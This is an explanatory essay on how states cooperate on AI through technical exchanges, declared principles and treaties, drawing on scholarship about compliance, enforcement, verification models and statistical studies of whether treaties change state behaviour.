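# Technical exchanges, declared principles and binding commitments in AI diplomacy

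## Forms of agreement and how to tell whether one works

States cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by exchanging technical knowledge between experts, declaring shared principles, or binding themselves by treaty. The choice is hardest for rival governments that each fear an accident with their own systems and also fear what the other will build if they alone hold back. Talks between their scientists commit neither side to anything, and a declaration announces the aims they have in common. If they accept binding limits, each has to find out whether the other is keeping to them.

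In a technical exchange, experts from different states work together or share knowledge. The British and American AI safety institutes, for example, tested one of Anthropic's models together in 2024. A declaration of principles is a joint, non-binding statement of general aims, with no specific action that anyone could check. One example is the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), an overview from a British research programme on development and diplomacy, lists the five values that the Principles recommend, among them accountability and "robustness, security and safety". A binding commitment is an obligation that a state accepts under international law, usually in a treaty. The leading example in AI is a framework convention that the Council of Europe (2026) describes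 as the first legally binding treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Governments also make political pledges, which are specific promises without legal obligation, such as "We will test every new model before release." A pledge differs from a principle such as "we value safety" because an outsider could in theory catch a government breaking the pledge. Principles have no legal force either, and the two often appear in the same communiqué. K4DD points out that governments can adopt non-binding texts of both kinds faster than treaties, and that more governments will join because a breach carries no built-in penalty.

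A document's legal force depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties, and its title is a poor guide to that. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* says that states often choose the word "declaration" deliberately to show that they do not intend to be bound, as with the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Yet the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, between Britain and China, is a treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the standard rulebook, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation".

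### Obligation, precision, delegation, and two more properties

Legal force is only one property of an agreement. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), the best-known attempt to separate these properties, distinguishes three. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the state, so that its conduct is subject to the rules and procedures of international law. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what the state must or must not do. Delegation means that states have authorized third parties, such as a court or an international agency, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The ratings below come from the paper and are rough.

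| Arrangement, as Abbott and colleagues rate it | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, the action plan of the 1992 Rio conference | Low | High | Moderate |
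| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low |

The two ozone agreements are both treaties on the same problem, made two years apart, but the earlier one consisted mostly of general exhortation, while the later one set out detailed, exact rules. The word "binding" therefore reveals rather little about what an agreement requires. Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, and Abbott and colleagues remark that many treaty provisions are so general that nobody can meaningfully assess compliance with them. Conversely, a conference declaration with no legal force could have exactly the same wording as a treaty.

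A precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour. A limit of 55 is precise but changes nothing, whereas "drive slowly" may bring them down to 40.

If an agreement is legally binding, a state that has suffered from a breach can bring a legal claim and use legal remedies, and the offender has to argue from the text, its purpose and its exceptions, not just its own interests. Under a non-binding text, the injured state has only political and moral complaints. Abbott and colleagues left open the empirical question of whether this makes much difference to conduct, at least where no court backs the rule. But they observed that states take great care over the wording, which suggests that governments believe it matters.

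Verification is how one party finds out whether another is keeping an agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that states sometimes rely on their own intelligence services for this, but may need formal inspections where a state could develop the weapon in secret. But the openness that would reassure a rival may also show it where to attack.

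Enforcement means penalizing a party that breaks an agreement. There is no world police force, so this falls mainly to the other parties. They may withdraw trade concessions or suspend aid, if the response is proportionate, and under the United Nations convention a serious breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other side to suspend or end it. Many treaties provide for little beyond that. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2020) found that about half of a random sample of agreements from the UN's treaty series had no provision for resolving disputes. Fewer than a third of the environmental agreements had one.

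States may leave these gaps deliberately. Guzman argues in *The Design of International Agreements* that features that make a promise more credible also increase the losses from breaking it, and that a violation leaves the parties worse off as a group. States therefore have a reason to omit such features, even from agreements they intend to keep.

An agreement can have either verification or legal force without the other. A government could open its laboratories to foreign experts under a political pledge, or sign a treaty that gives no one the right to inspect them.

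### Signature, ratification and withdrawal

A state's signature is enough to bind it to some treaties, mostly routine ones between two states. Large multilateral treaties usually also require ratification, the later act by which a state consents to be bound, although news reports tend to treat the signing ceremony as the moment of commitment. The time between signing and ratification allows a government to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. Until it ratifies, a signatory's one duty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not join.

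Ratification by one state is often not enough either. A treaty enters into force, meaning that its obligations begin to apply, on the conditions set in its text, commonly a minimum number of ratifications. For the AI convention, the Council of Europe gives that number as five, including at least three of its member states, followed by a wait of about three months. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories, including the United States and Britain, but only one ratification, by the European Union. Although the convention was written to be legally binding, its main provisions did not yet bind anyone. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so the treaty still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

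Once a treaty is in force, the parties must perform it in good faith, and under the United Nations convention a state may not use its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, a state can leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Most arms control treaties, Abbott and colleagues report, repeat a clause from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 that lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. A binding commitment is thus harder to drop than a pledge, but how much harder depends on the exit clause.

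### Compliance, effect and verifiable safety gain

Suppose several states each agree to train at most two frontier models a year, meaning models at or near the highest capability yet reached. One state has hardly any AI chips and would not have trained any frontier models anyway, so it complies fully without changing what it does. Another has a large AI industry and would have trained ten, but trains four because of the agreement. It is in breach, even though the agreement led it to train six fewer models.

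People often confuse compliance, effect and depth, but simple arithmetic distinguishes them. Suppose a state would have trained *p* models without an agreement, and trains *a* models under an agreement that sets a limit of *L*. The state complies if *a* is no greater than *L*. The agreement's effect is *p* − *a*. Its depth, or how far it requires the state to depart from what it would have done anyway, is *p* − *L* when that number is positive. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, made depth central to the study of treaties, because a record of near-perfect compliance may only mean that states promised very little.

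Some treaties have had high compliance while requiring little change in behavior. Raustiala (2000) writes in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* that, for most of their history, the whaling treaties set total quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance was close to perfect on paper. Raustiala also includes the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since many of its members promised only to remain without nuclear weapons. That must be right for most of them, but it is less obvious for the few that had the means to build a bomb and some reason to want one. Russia's position under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change is a clearer example. Meyer (2014) explains in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* that the protocol measured emissions cuts against 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia had already made enormous reductions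 by the time it ratified, for reasons unrelated to climate policy.

Meyer's main point is that a breach does not prove that a treaty had no effect. A human rights treaty may push a government to treat its prisoners better year after year, even while the government remains in violation. Some governments even join expecting that they or their successors will fall short, because reformers at home can use the shortfall to press for change. Compliance is also an imprecise measure because a state whose conduct is better than a treaty requires can let it get worse without breaking the rule, as Putnam observes in *Resurrecting Compliance*.

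A verifiable safety gain is a reduction in risk that parties other than the one making the promise can confirm. An agreement can have an effect without producing such a gain. In the example, inspectors might be able to count the four models that the large state trained, but they could only estimate that it would have trained ten without the agreement. A confirmed figure for the year before the agreement would help them make that estimate. Training six fewer models also might not reduce risk, because the state might have used the compute it saved (the computing hardware and processing used in training) to make the remaining four more powerful and more dangerous.

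A state's own word is not enough to confirm that it has kept its promise. In the whaling case, Raustiala notes later evidence that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its catch data to appear within the quotas. But a safety gain of this kind does not require a promise. If experts from two countries find a flaw in a model together, and both can later see that the developer has fixed it, the gain is real and confirmed without a treaty.

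### Five tests and the evidence for them

These distinctions lead to five questions about any agreement. What did the parties promise? What would they have done anyway? What changed? Who besides the state that made the promise could confirm the change? How long did the change last?

The ban on permanently blinding lasers shows why all of these questions are worth asking. CNAS counts an arms control agreement as a success when it restrains what states do, and judges that this one has worked remarkably well. But the ban permits lasers that dazzle soldiers temporarily, which serve much the same purpose on the battlefield, so armies gave up little by accepting it. The promise was clear and states have mostly kept it, though it is uncertain how much they would have built and used blinding lasers without it. Other cases show why it matters how long restraint lasts. Early in the twentieth century,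 states tried to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, and CNAS finds that they held back at first, until the practical difficulties of restraint in wartime became plain. Raustiala similarly warns against judging compliance at a single moment. After 1991, the post-Soviet states met many environmental targets because their factories had closed, so their compliance might not have lasted if the factories reopened.

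No one kind of evidence answers all five questions. Theory can show when a self-interested government would keep a promise, but not how often real governments are in that position. Statistical studies of many states can detect an average difference between those inside and outside a treaty. However, states choose which treaties to join, so in a careless comparison the conduct that led them to join looks like an effect of the treaty. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who may talk, promise or punish, but they study individuals in artificial settings rather than governments. Historical cases show in detail how an agreement worked and who checked it, though historians can seldom be sure what would have happened without it, and a determined advocate can usually find a case for either side. The record of AI agreements is the most direct evidence, but there is the least of it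 because most of the agreements are only a few years old. Engineering work on verification can establish whether an outsider would be able to check a given commitment, but not whether any government would allow the outsider access.

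## Why states keep agreements, and when legal force matters

Governments keep many agreements that no court or army could enforce, and scholars disagree about why. On the managerial view, states generally mean to comply, and the best response to a breach is to help or persuade the state to comply. On the enforcement view, states comply mainly because they have promised little, and more demanding agreements would need penalties. Strict limits on frontier models would be demanding, at least for the states that lead in AI.

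### The managerial view

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) explicitly assume that states generally tend to keep their treaties. Lawyers like to quote Louis Henkin's remark that nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time", but Chayes and Chayes knew of no evidence for it and doubted that anyone could easily collect any. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its border with Jordan, which is hard to express as a rate of compliance. The opposite claim, that states break their word whenever it benefits them, is just as hard to test.

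Their reasons for the assumption are largely about how governments work. Officials have little time, so once a government has adopted a rule, they tend to follow it instead of weighing the pros and cons again, and anyone who proposes an outright breach will find it hard to persuade colleagues. States also help to write the treaties they join. About a dozen American agencies and White House offices had a say in the first ozone treaty, and after years of such bargaining the text usually suits the governments that have to follow it.

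Officials also feel obliged to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes illustrate this with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles. Without the treaty, the United States would have answered a Soviet defence system with a suitable military or political response. With the treaty in force, the same system would have broken a solemn promise, and the resulting hostility would have affected every part of the relationship.

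Chayes and Chayes think that deliberate cheating is rarely the reason a state fails to comply with an agreement. Often the text is ambiguous. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the "periphery" of a country's territory, and the Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably allowed. In other cases the state lacks the means to comply. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of ozone-damaging chemicals, and most of the others were developing countries without the necessary expertise. A third cause is that social and economic conditions change slowly, or in ways the drafters did not foresee.

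Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend clearer rules, technical and financial help, more openness about what each party is doing, and talks when something looks wrong. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organize and of doubtful value. They also think a treaty can survive a fair amount of misconduct. Their main example is a later Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, 700 kilometres from the nearest border, which most observers regarded as a deliberate breach of the ABM Treaty. The United States complained for years but never seriously considered leaving the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

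The Krasnoyarsk case is less favourable to the managerial view than it first appears, because Washington had also tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, would count that as enforcement. Downs includes any threatened loss that could offset the gain from cheating, such as a withheld loan or exclusion from another joint project, whether or not the treaty mentions it. Lawyers tend to look for penalties in the text and find few. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "enforcement" covers.

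### The enforcement reply

Downs and colleagues accept that states generally comply with agreements, but deny that this makes enforcement unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where school orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She counts few wrong notes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

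Governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect the parties to break. A high rate of compliance therefore cannot show that governments would keep a more demanding agreement. Later statistical work has tried to correct for this selection effect.

Downs and colleagues use arms treaties to show how little an agreement can require of states. The second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty, SALT II, allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40 percent and total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent, which was close to what both superpowers had planned. They are similarly unimpressed by the Montreal Protocol, since most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it. That seems a little harsh, because the protocol began with a 50 percent cut in consumption of the main chemicals, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out completely.

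Downs and colleagues also admit that some cases fit their argument poorly. The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) and the first strategic arms reduction treaty required deep cuts but had no enforcement provisions. They reply that the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so nobody can say how many weapons it would have kept without the treaties. This is reasonable, but it makes the two treaties poor evidence for either school.

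### Coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas

The two schools differ mainly over what kind of problem states usually face. In a coordination problem, each state does best by following the same rule as the others. Downs's examples include procedures for emergencies at sea and for giving notice of a nuclear accident. States may argue over which rule to adopt, but once they settle on one, no state gains by abandoning it, so talks between experts or a joint declaration can be enough. Choosing a common format for reporting dangerous flaws in AI models would probably be a coordination problem.

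In a prisoner's dilemma, both states are better off if both hold back than if neither does, but each does even better by going ahead while the other holds back. A cap on the training of frontier models would have this structure if each government cared more about getting ahead of its rival than about the risk added by trying. Announcing a shared aim does not remove the temptation to cheat. In standard theory, states keep such an agreement only if they would gain nothing by cheating, although people in laboratory experiments do not always behave as the theory predicts.

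Downs observes that young regional bodies, such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in its early years, often produce little more than statements of principle and forums for negotiation, which give members little reason to defect. Governments' compliance with such texts is therefore little evidence of what they would do under a costly limit. However, game theory cannot show which kind of problem is more common, and Downs and colleagues concede that their argument "fizzles" if prisoner's dilemmas are rare in the areas that matter.

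When states face the same dilemma repeatedly, the threat of losing future cooperation can deter them from cheating. Downs and colleagues model this with tariffs. Two states each start with a tariff of 100 percent, the level they would choose without a treaty, and consider cutting both tariffs by the same proportion. If one cheats by raising its tariff, the other abandons the treaty for a set number of periods and both return to high tariffs. Each state values a gain in the next period at 95 percent of the same gain now, a discount factor of 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent.

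With these assumptions, a threat to abandon the treaty for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. A state gives up little by making a small cut, so it has little reason to cheat. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the threatened punishment has to last longer. Even if the injured state would never cooperate again, the threat can sustain a cut of at most 37.19 percent. Both states might prefer a larger cut, but neither could rely on the other to keep to it.

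The exact ceiling depends on the payoffs that Downs and colleagues chose, so it does not carry over to real trade negotiations. The general result is that deeper agreements need stronger penalties. A penalty must make the cheater lose at least as much as it gained by cheating, which may be more or less than the victim lost.

### How likely must detection be?

In the tariff example, the injured state can see that the other has cheated, but a secret AI project might be much harder to detect. The calculation below uses invented payoffs to show how the chance of detection affects the decision to cheat.

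Suppose two states have agreed on a limit. A state receives R in each period while both comply. If it cheats, it receives a larger amount, T, in each period until the other side finds out. After that the agreement collapses and it receives P, which is less than R, in every later period. Let q be the chance of detection in each period and d the discount factor. A state that always complies expects R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−d). Call the value of cheating V. The cheater gets T now. By the next period it has either been caught, with probability q, or is in the same position as before:

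V = T + d·[q·P/(1−d) + (1−q)·V]

Solving for V and comparing it with R/(1−d) gives the condition under which complying pays:

d·q·(R−P) ≥ (1−d)·(T−R)

The left side represents the future cooperation the cheater risks losing, and the right side represents the immediate gain from cheating. With R = 3, T = 5 and P = 1, the condition reduces to q ≥ (1−d)/d.

| Discount factor (d) | Required chance of detection per period (q) |
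|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |

A modest risk of exposure is enough to keep a patient state from cheating if it expects the relationship to last. But the discount factor, d, must also include the chance that there will be a next period. If a government thinks that each year the AI race has an even chance of ending before the next, its d can be no higher than 0.5, and only certain detection within the year would deter it. Below 0.5, even certain detection fails. The problem is worse if both sides know exactly when the race will end. Neither has anything to lose by cheating in the last period, so neither has a reason to hold back in the period before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

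Faster checks can help. If the states in the 0.5 case could detect and respond to a breach every month instead of every year, the monthly discount factor would be about 0.94, and the required chance of detection would be about 6 percent a month, or 52 percent over a year. Making cheating less profitable also helps. If T were 4 instead of 5, states that checked yearly would need to detect only half of all cheating.

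States can also limit something easier to see. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to reduce oil pollution by restricting what tankers discharged at sea, and discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance was almost perfect. The managerial school credits the new system's openness, since officials can look at a tank in port. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain ships without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Because the tank requirement and the detention power were introduced together, it is unclear from this case how much either would have done alone.

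The detection condition ignores false alarms, which would lead states to punish innocent partners and so make an agreement less worth keeping. It also assumes that states always punish the breaches they find, but a high q does not deter a rival that expects no response. According to a historian cited by Downs and colleagues, Japan broke the naval treaties between the world wars "seriously, systematically, and often clandestinely". The United States missed most of these violations, and domestic politics held it back from responding to the ones it knew about or suspected. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, believes that the United States is habitually reluctant to act on an opponent's breaches because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Chayes and Chayes saw much the same restraint in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration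 kept reporting Soviet violations to Congress but stayed in the treaties. They thought it sensible to accept this in order to keep the main limits in place.

### When inspection reveals too much

The calculation also leaves out the burden of detection, which may require a state to open its own facilities. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this burden is the main obstacle to arms control. Arms control agreements are uncommon. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

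In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. In each period a secret effort succeeds with probability λ, and if it has not succeeded, the other side detects it with probability τ. When the watching state relies only on its own spies and satellites, a deal can hold if

δ·[λ + τ(1−λ)]·S ≥ δ·λ·(W−V) − k

Here δ is the discount factor, S is the two sides' combined gain from a deal compared with its collapse, and k is the cost of trying to arm. W is what the cheater could obtain once it had the new weapons, and V is what it would get if the other side caught and punished it. The left side of the condition is the largest reward the deal could offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance of losing it through cheating. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. Unlike the simpler condition above, this one allows for a cheater that gains a lasting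 advantage before anyone notices.

The inequality implies that a state with advanced skills needs closer watching, because its secret programme is more likely to succeed quickly. A total ban on nuclear weapons needs closer watching than a limit of a hundred weapons, since a few hidden bombs matter more when nobody else has any. Arms control is harder still when the technology has civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, and that states do not want to lose the civilian ones through arms control.

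If outside observation is too weak, the state can admit inspectors, which raises τ. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspectors learned only whether the state was arming, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would notice a breach at once and respond as it would have without a deal, so signing would put neither side at a military disadvantage and would save both the cost of an arms race.

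But inspectors usually learn other things too, such as where a base is weak or how good its other weapons are. This creates the transparency-security trade-off. There must be enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack or to build up its own forces. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements.

Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest case. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it was also trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so inspectors who examined it would have learned how to reach him. Iraq obstructed visits to sites connected with his security even though, by 1996, it no longer had active programmes to conceal. American officials read the obstruction as a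 sign of guilt.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which their spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspection. Britain opposed inspection partly because its own stocks of war material were dangerously low and it did not want others to know. Even with warships, the British Admiralty assumed it would notice extra ships or large excesses in size but accepted that it might miss small ones, and some of Japan's cheating involved the size of its ships.

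Coe and Vaynman chose their cases, so the cases show that the trade-off has blocked agreements but not how often. Still, the arms races in those cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The INF treaty suggests that careful design can make the trade-off milder. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The negotiators settled on narrower access, with a sensor at one missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles.

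States could also use a neutral inspector who reports only whether a party is complying, if both sides trust the inspector to be honest and to keep spies out. American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. AI inspectors would similarly need to confirm what a data centre is doing without exposing the models inside it.

States can reach agreements even when they are unsure of a rival's intentions. Vaynman argues that states sure of each other's hostility see no point in a deal, while those sure of each other's goodwill don't need a formal one. When political upheaval in a rival country makes its intentions harder to read, former enemies may think a deal worth trying, but only with intrusive monitoring.

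### What legal force adds

Legal force is not one of these conditions. A satellite detects a missile silo equally well whether a treaty or a communiqué sets the limit on silos. But a binding text may change what governments are willing to promise, and may make the consequences of a breach more serious.

The main argument for non-binding agreements is that governments will promise more in them than in treaties. Governments can also adopt them faster, conclude them quietly and revise them as circumstances change. Speed and ease of revision matter for AI, where a limit on computing power might be out of date within a year or two. Informal agreements can also address major issues, such as the Cuban missile crisis, which the United States and the Soviet Union ended with an informal bargain.

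Governments may also promise more when a failure would not break the law. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, describes research on trade in which governments could not predict which industries would later demand protection. They wanted weak penalties because they might have to break the rules themselves, and severe penalties would have made an ambitious treaty too risky. Guzman's point that stronger commitments make a breach more damaging also suggests that governments will be cautious about making them.

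A deeper promise is better only if the government delivers enough of it. A government might be willing either to accept a treaty obliging it to cut its largest AI training runs by a tenth or to pledge informally to cut them by a third. If it would fully honour the treaty, the pledge achieves more only if the government carries out more than three-tenths of it.

Starting with a vague agreement can also give states time to learn. The first ozone treaty committed states to little beyond cooperation on research and policy, but they agreed on actual cuts once scientists were surer of the damage. Chayes and Chayes find the same sequence in European agreements on air pollution. Stricter commitments followed in these cases, but they may not always. Downs and colleagues describe a plan for the Mediterranean Sea that won general agreement by leaving out any meaningful restriction on dumping, after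 which pollution increased.

International courts can combine hard and soft law. According to Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, a tribunal's ruling binds only the parties to the dispute. For everyone else, it is a non-binding interpretation of binding rules, so it can develop the law without the consent of every state.

The case for legal form begins with reputation. Simmons explains that in many theories of cooperation, states keep agreements because they expect that breaking one for a quick gain will hurt them more in the long run, as other states become hesitant to deal with them. If breaking a treaty damages a reputation more than breaking a pledge does, legal form lowers P in the detection condition. But it does so only if other states find out about the breach. Dai describes information about compliance as the basis of both reputation and reciprocity, so legal force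 is a poor substitute for verification. Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power, doubt that reputation restrains major states when important interests are at stake, and AI may well involve such interests.

Legal form can also give a treaty supporters at home. In the United States and many other countries, treaties become part of domestic law. Downs adds that a government can more easily reassure companies that fear unfair foreign competition if it can point to a formal procedure with real penalties. But precise legal obligations may also rouse opponents. Goldstein and Martin, in Simmons and Steinberg's collection *International Law and International Relations* (2007), warn that this may have happened in trade, where weaker rules had already sustained a great deal of liberalization.

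Even a treaty with a loose exit clause can be politically hard to leave. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, which the ABM Treaty, as traditionally understood, did not allow. The administration tried to reinterpret the treaty because withdrawing would have been politically harder at home, but Congress insisted that tests follow the traditional reading. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to review each test, and Chayes and Chayes report that the unit applied its rules conscientiously. The treaty therefore had some influence on American conduct, though the Soviet government could not confirm this, because the rules were secret and some of the design limits that made the tests lawful were not necessarily visible from outside.

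## Statistical studies of what treaties achieve

The ABM Treaty's influence on American missile defence is a single case. The largest study of how often treaties change what governments do is a 2022 meta-analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which statistically pooled the results of earlier studies. It found that treaties outside trade and finance had no measurable effect in the intended direction.

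### The 2022 meta-analysis

Steven Hoffman, who led the ten-year project, describes the search in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The team screened 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Only the 82 higher-quality studies went into the pooled analysis. Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in the Nautilus interview *Do International Treaties Work?* that these were the ones that reported their results in enough detail. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

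Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, sort the treaties into six areas. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. The treaty with the most harmful results was the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with worse human rights practices, more child labour and no improvement in health. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

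The team also compared four design features in the treaties outside trade and finance: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. The team defined enforcement as the power of a court, committee or other legal authority to impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion from a treaty body. Poirier told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked with or without it. That may be because a trading partner can respond to a breach with tariffs even when the treaty provides no penalty, and Downs would also call such retaliation enforcement.

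The finding that oversight and transparency made no difference may be weaker evidence against building AI agreements on verification than it seems. In fields such as human rights, oversight usually means sending periodic reports to a committee, which is much less intrusive than putting an inspector in a missile factory.

The evidence on security treaties is especially limited. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties in the five disappointing areas "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied" with rigorous methods, and a pooled average does not distinguish between these possibilities. The review included only treaties with more than two parties, which excluded the Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, such as the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty. It also began as a project about health. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*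 (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), the plan that the team published in advance, proposed to study health-related outcomes, including social conditions such as armed conflict, poverty and trade. Reductions in a country's missile stockpile did not clearly fall within that scope.

The average is also hard to interpret. The studies measure outcomes as different as child labour and trade, so the team converted the results to a common scale, the Z-statistic. This is normally an estimate divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. A small effect in a very large study can therefore score higher than a large effect in a small one, so a good score is a sign that a treaty had an effect but a poor guide to the size of that effect.

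Hoffman and colleagues said they intended to pool a broad range of treaties and outcomes, expected the results to vary a great deal, and planned to look for the reasons afterwards. That is defensible for a first survey of a field. But an average over 53 treaties can obscure a few that worked very well, and those 53 were not a random sample of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence. The meta-analysis gives good reason to doubt that treaties work by default, but much weaker support for Poirier and Hoffman's advice that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

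Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also did better, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries. Treaties negotiated through economic bodies such as the OECD had measurable effects, while those negotiated through United Nations agencies did not. This difference is hard to interpret because economic bodies mostly negotiate economic treaties, which did better anyway.

The other result is that studies found the largest effects when they looked for a change at the time states signed a treaty, much smaller effects at ratification, and none at entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves, with their publicity and contact between officials, may matter more than the legal obligation. If so, a non-binding agreement might achieve much of what a treaty does. Another explanation is that governments may sign treaties when they have already decided to change.

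### The dispute over Article VIII

The best-known argument about this problem concerns a rule on foreign currency. Governments that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for current transactions. For example, the authorities should make foreign currency available to an importer who owes money abroad. IMF members choose whether and when to accept this obligation, but they cannot later withdraw from it. The rule suits statistical study because each country commits on a known date and the IMF publishes data from which outsiders can infer whether it complies.

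Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that the legal commitment changes what governments do, even though the IMF rarely punishes those that break it. Investors and traders can take their business elsewhere, and they lose more trust in a government that breaks a public legal promise than in one that does the same thing without having made the promise.

In the raw data, which cover up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, countries that had accepted Article VIII had payment restrictions in 26 percent of the years observed, compared with 76 percent for countries that had not. After controlling for economic conditions and other measurable differences, Simmons estimated the effect of the commitment at up to 27 percentage points.

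von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, suspected that much of this smaller gap was still a selection effect. The IMF generally urged countries to accept the obligation only after they had lifted most of their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share restricting payments fell sharply, from 70 to 31 percent, starting about four years before signature. In those four years they already behaved much like countries that had signed. Comparing signatories with non-signatories is then rather like judging a drug by comparing people who chose to take it with people who did not.

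In simplified form, the problem involves two equations:

tendency to sign = a·W + u

tendency to restrict payments = b·X + t·S + e

W and X are factors that researchers can measure, such as economic growth. S is 1 if the country has signed and 0 if it has not, and t is the effect of signing. The terms u and e cover all unmeasured factors, such as a finance minister's belief in open markets. A minister with that belief is more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments, so u tends to be high when e is low. An ordinary regression then includes the effect of the minister's belief in its estimate of t, which makes the treaty's effect look stronger than it is.

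The full model has separate equations for signatories and non-signatories, and it estimates the correlation between the unmeasured terms. For signatories the correlation was −0.53, a strong sign of selection. Correcting for selection reduced the estimated effect of signing to about 13 points for countries that had recently lifted restrictions, and to almost nothing for those that had been free of them for longer. In von Stein's view, the treaty itself had little power to constrain.

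Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Usually only governments that mean to comply will sign, but they may later be tempted to break the treaty, and a government that has staked its reputation will try harder to resist. Some governments may also have lifted their restrictions early because they were planning to sign, in which case the treaty caused part of the change that came before it. Von Stein had anticipated this last argument and thought it unlikely, partly because countries behaved best in the year they signed and somewhat worse afterwards.

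Simmons and Hopkins also reran the statistical model without its correction for selection, changing nothing else. The estimate rose only from 13 points to 16, so most of the fall from 27 came from other choices, such as how to account for the time since a country last restricted payments. They also objected that the model was statistically inconsistent, meaning that its estimates would not converge on the true value even with unlimited data.

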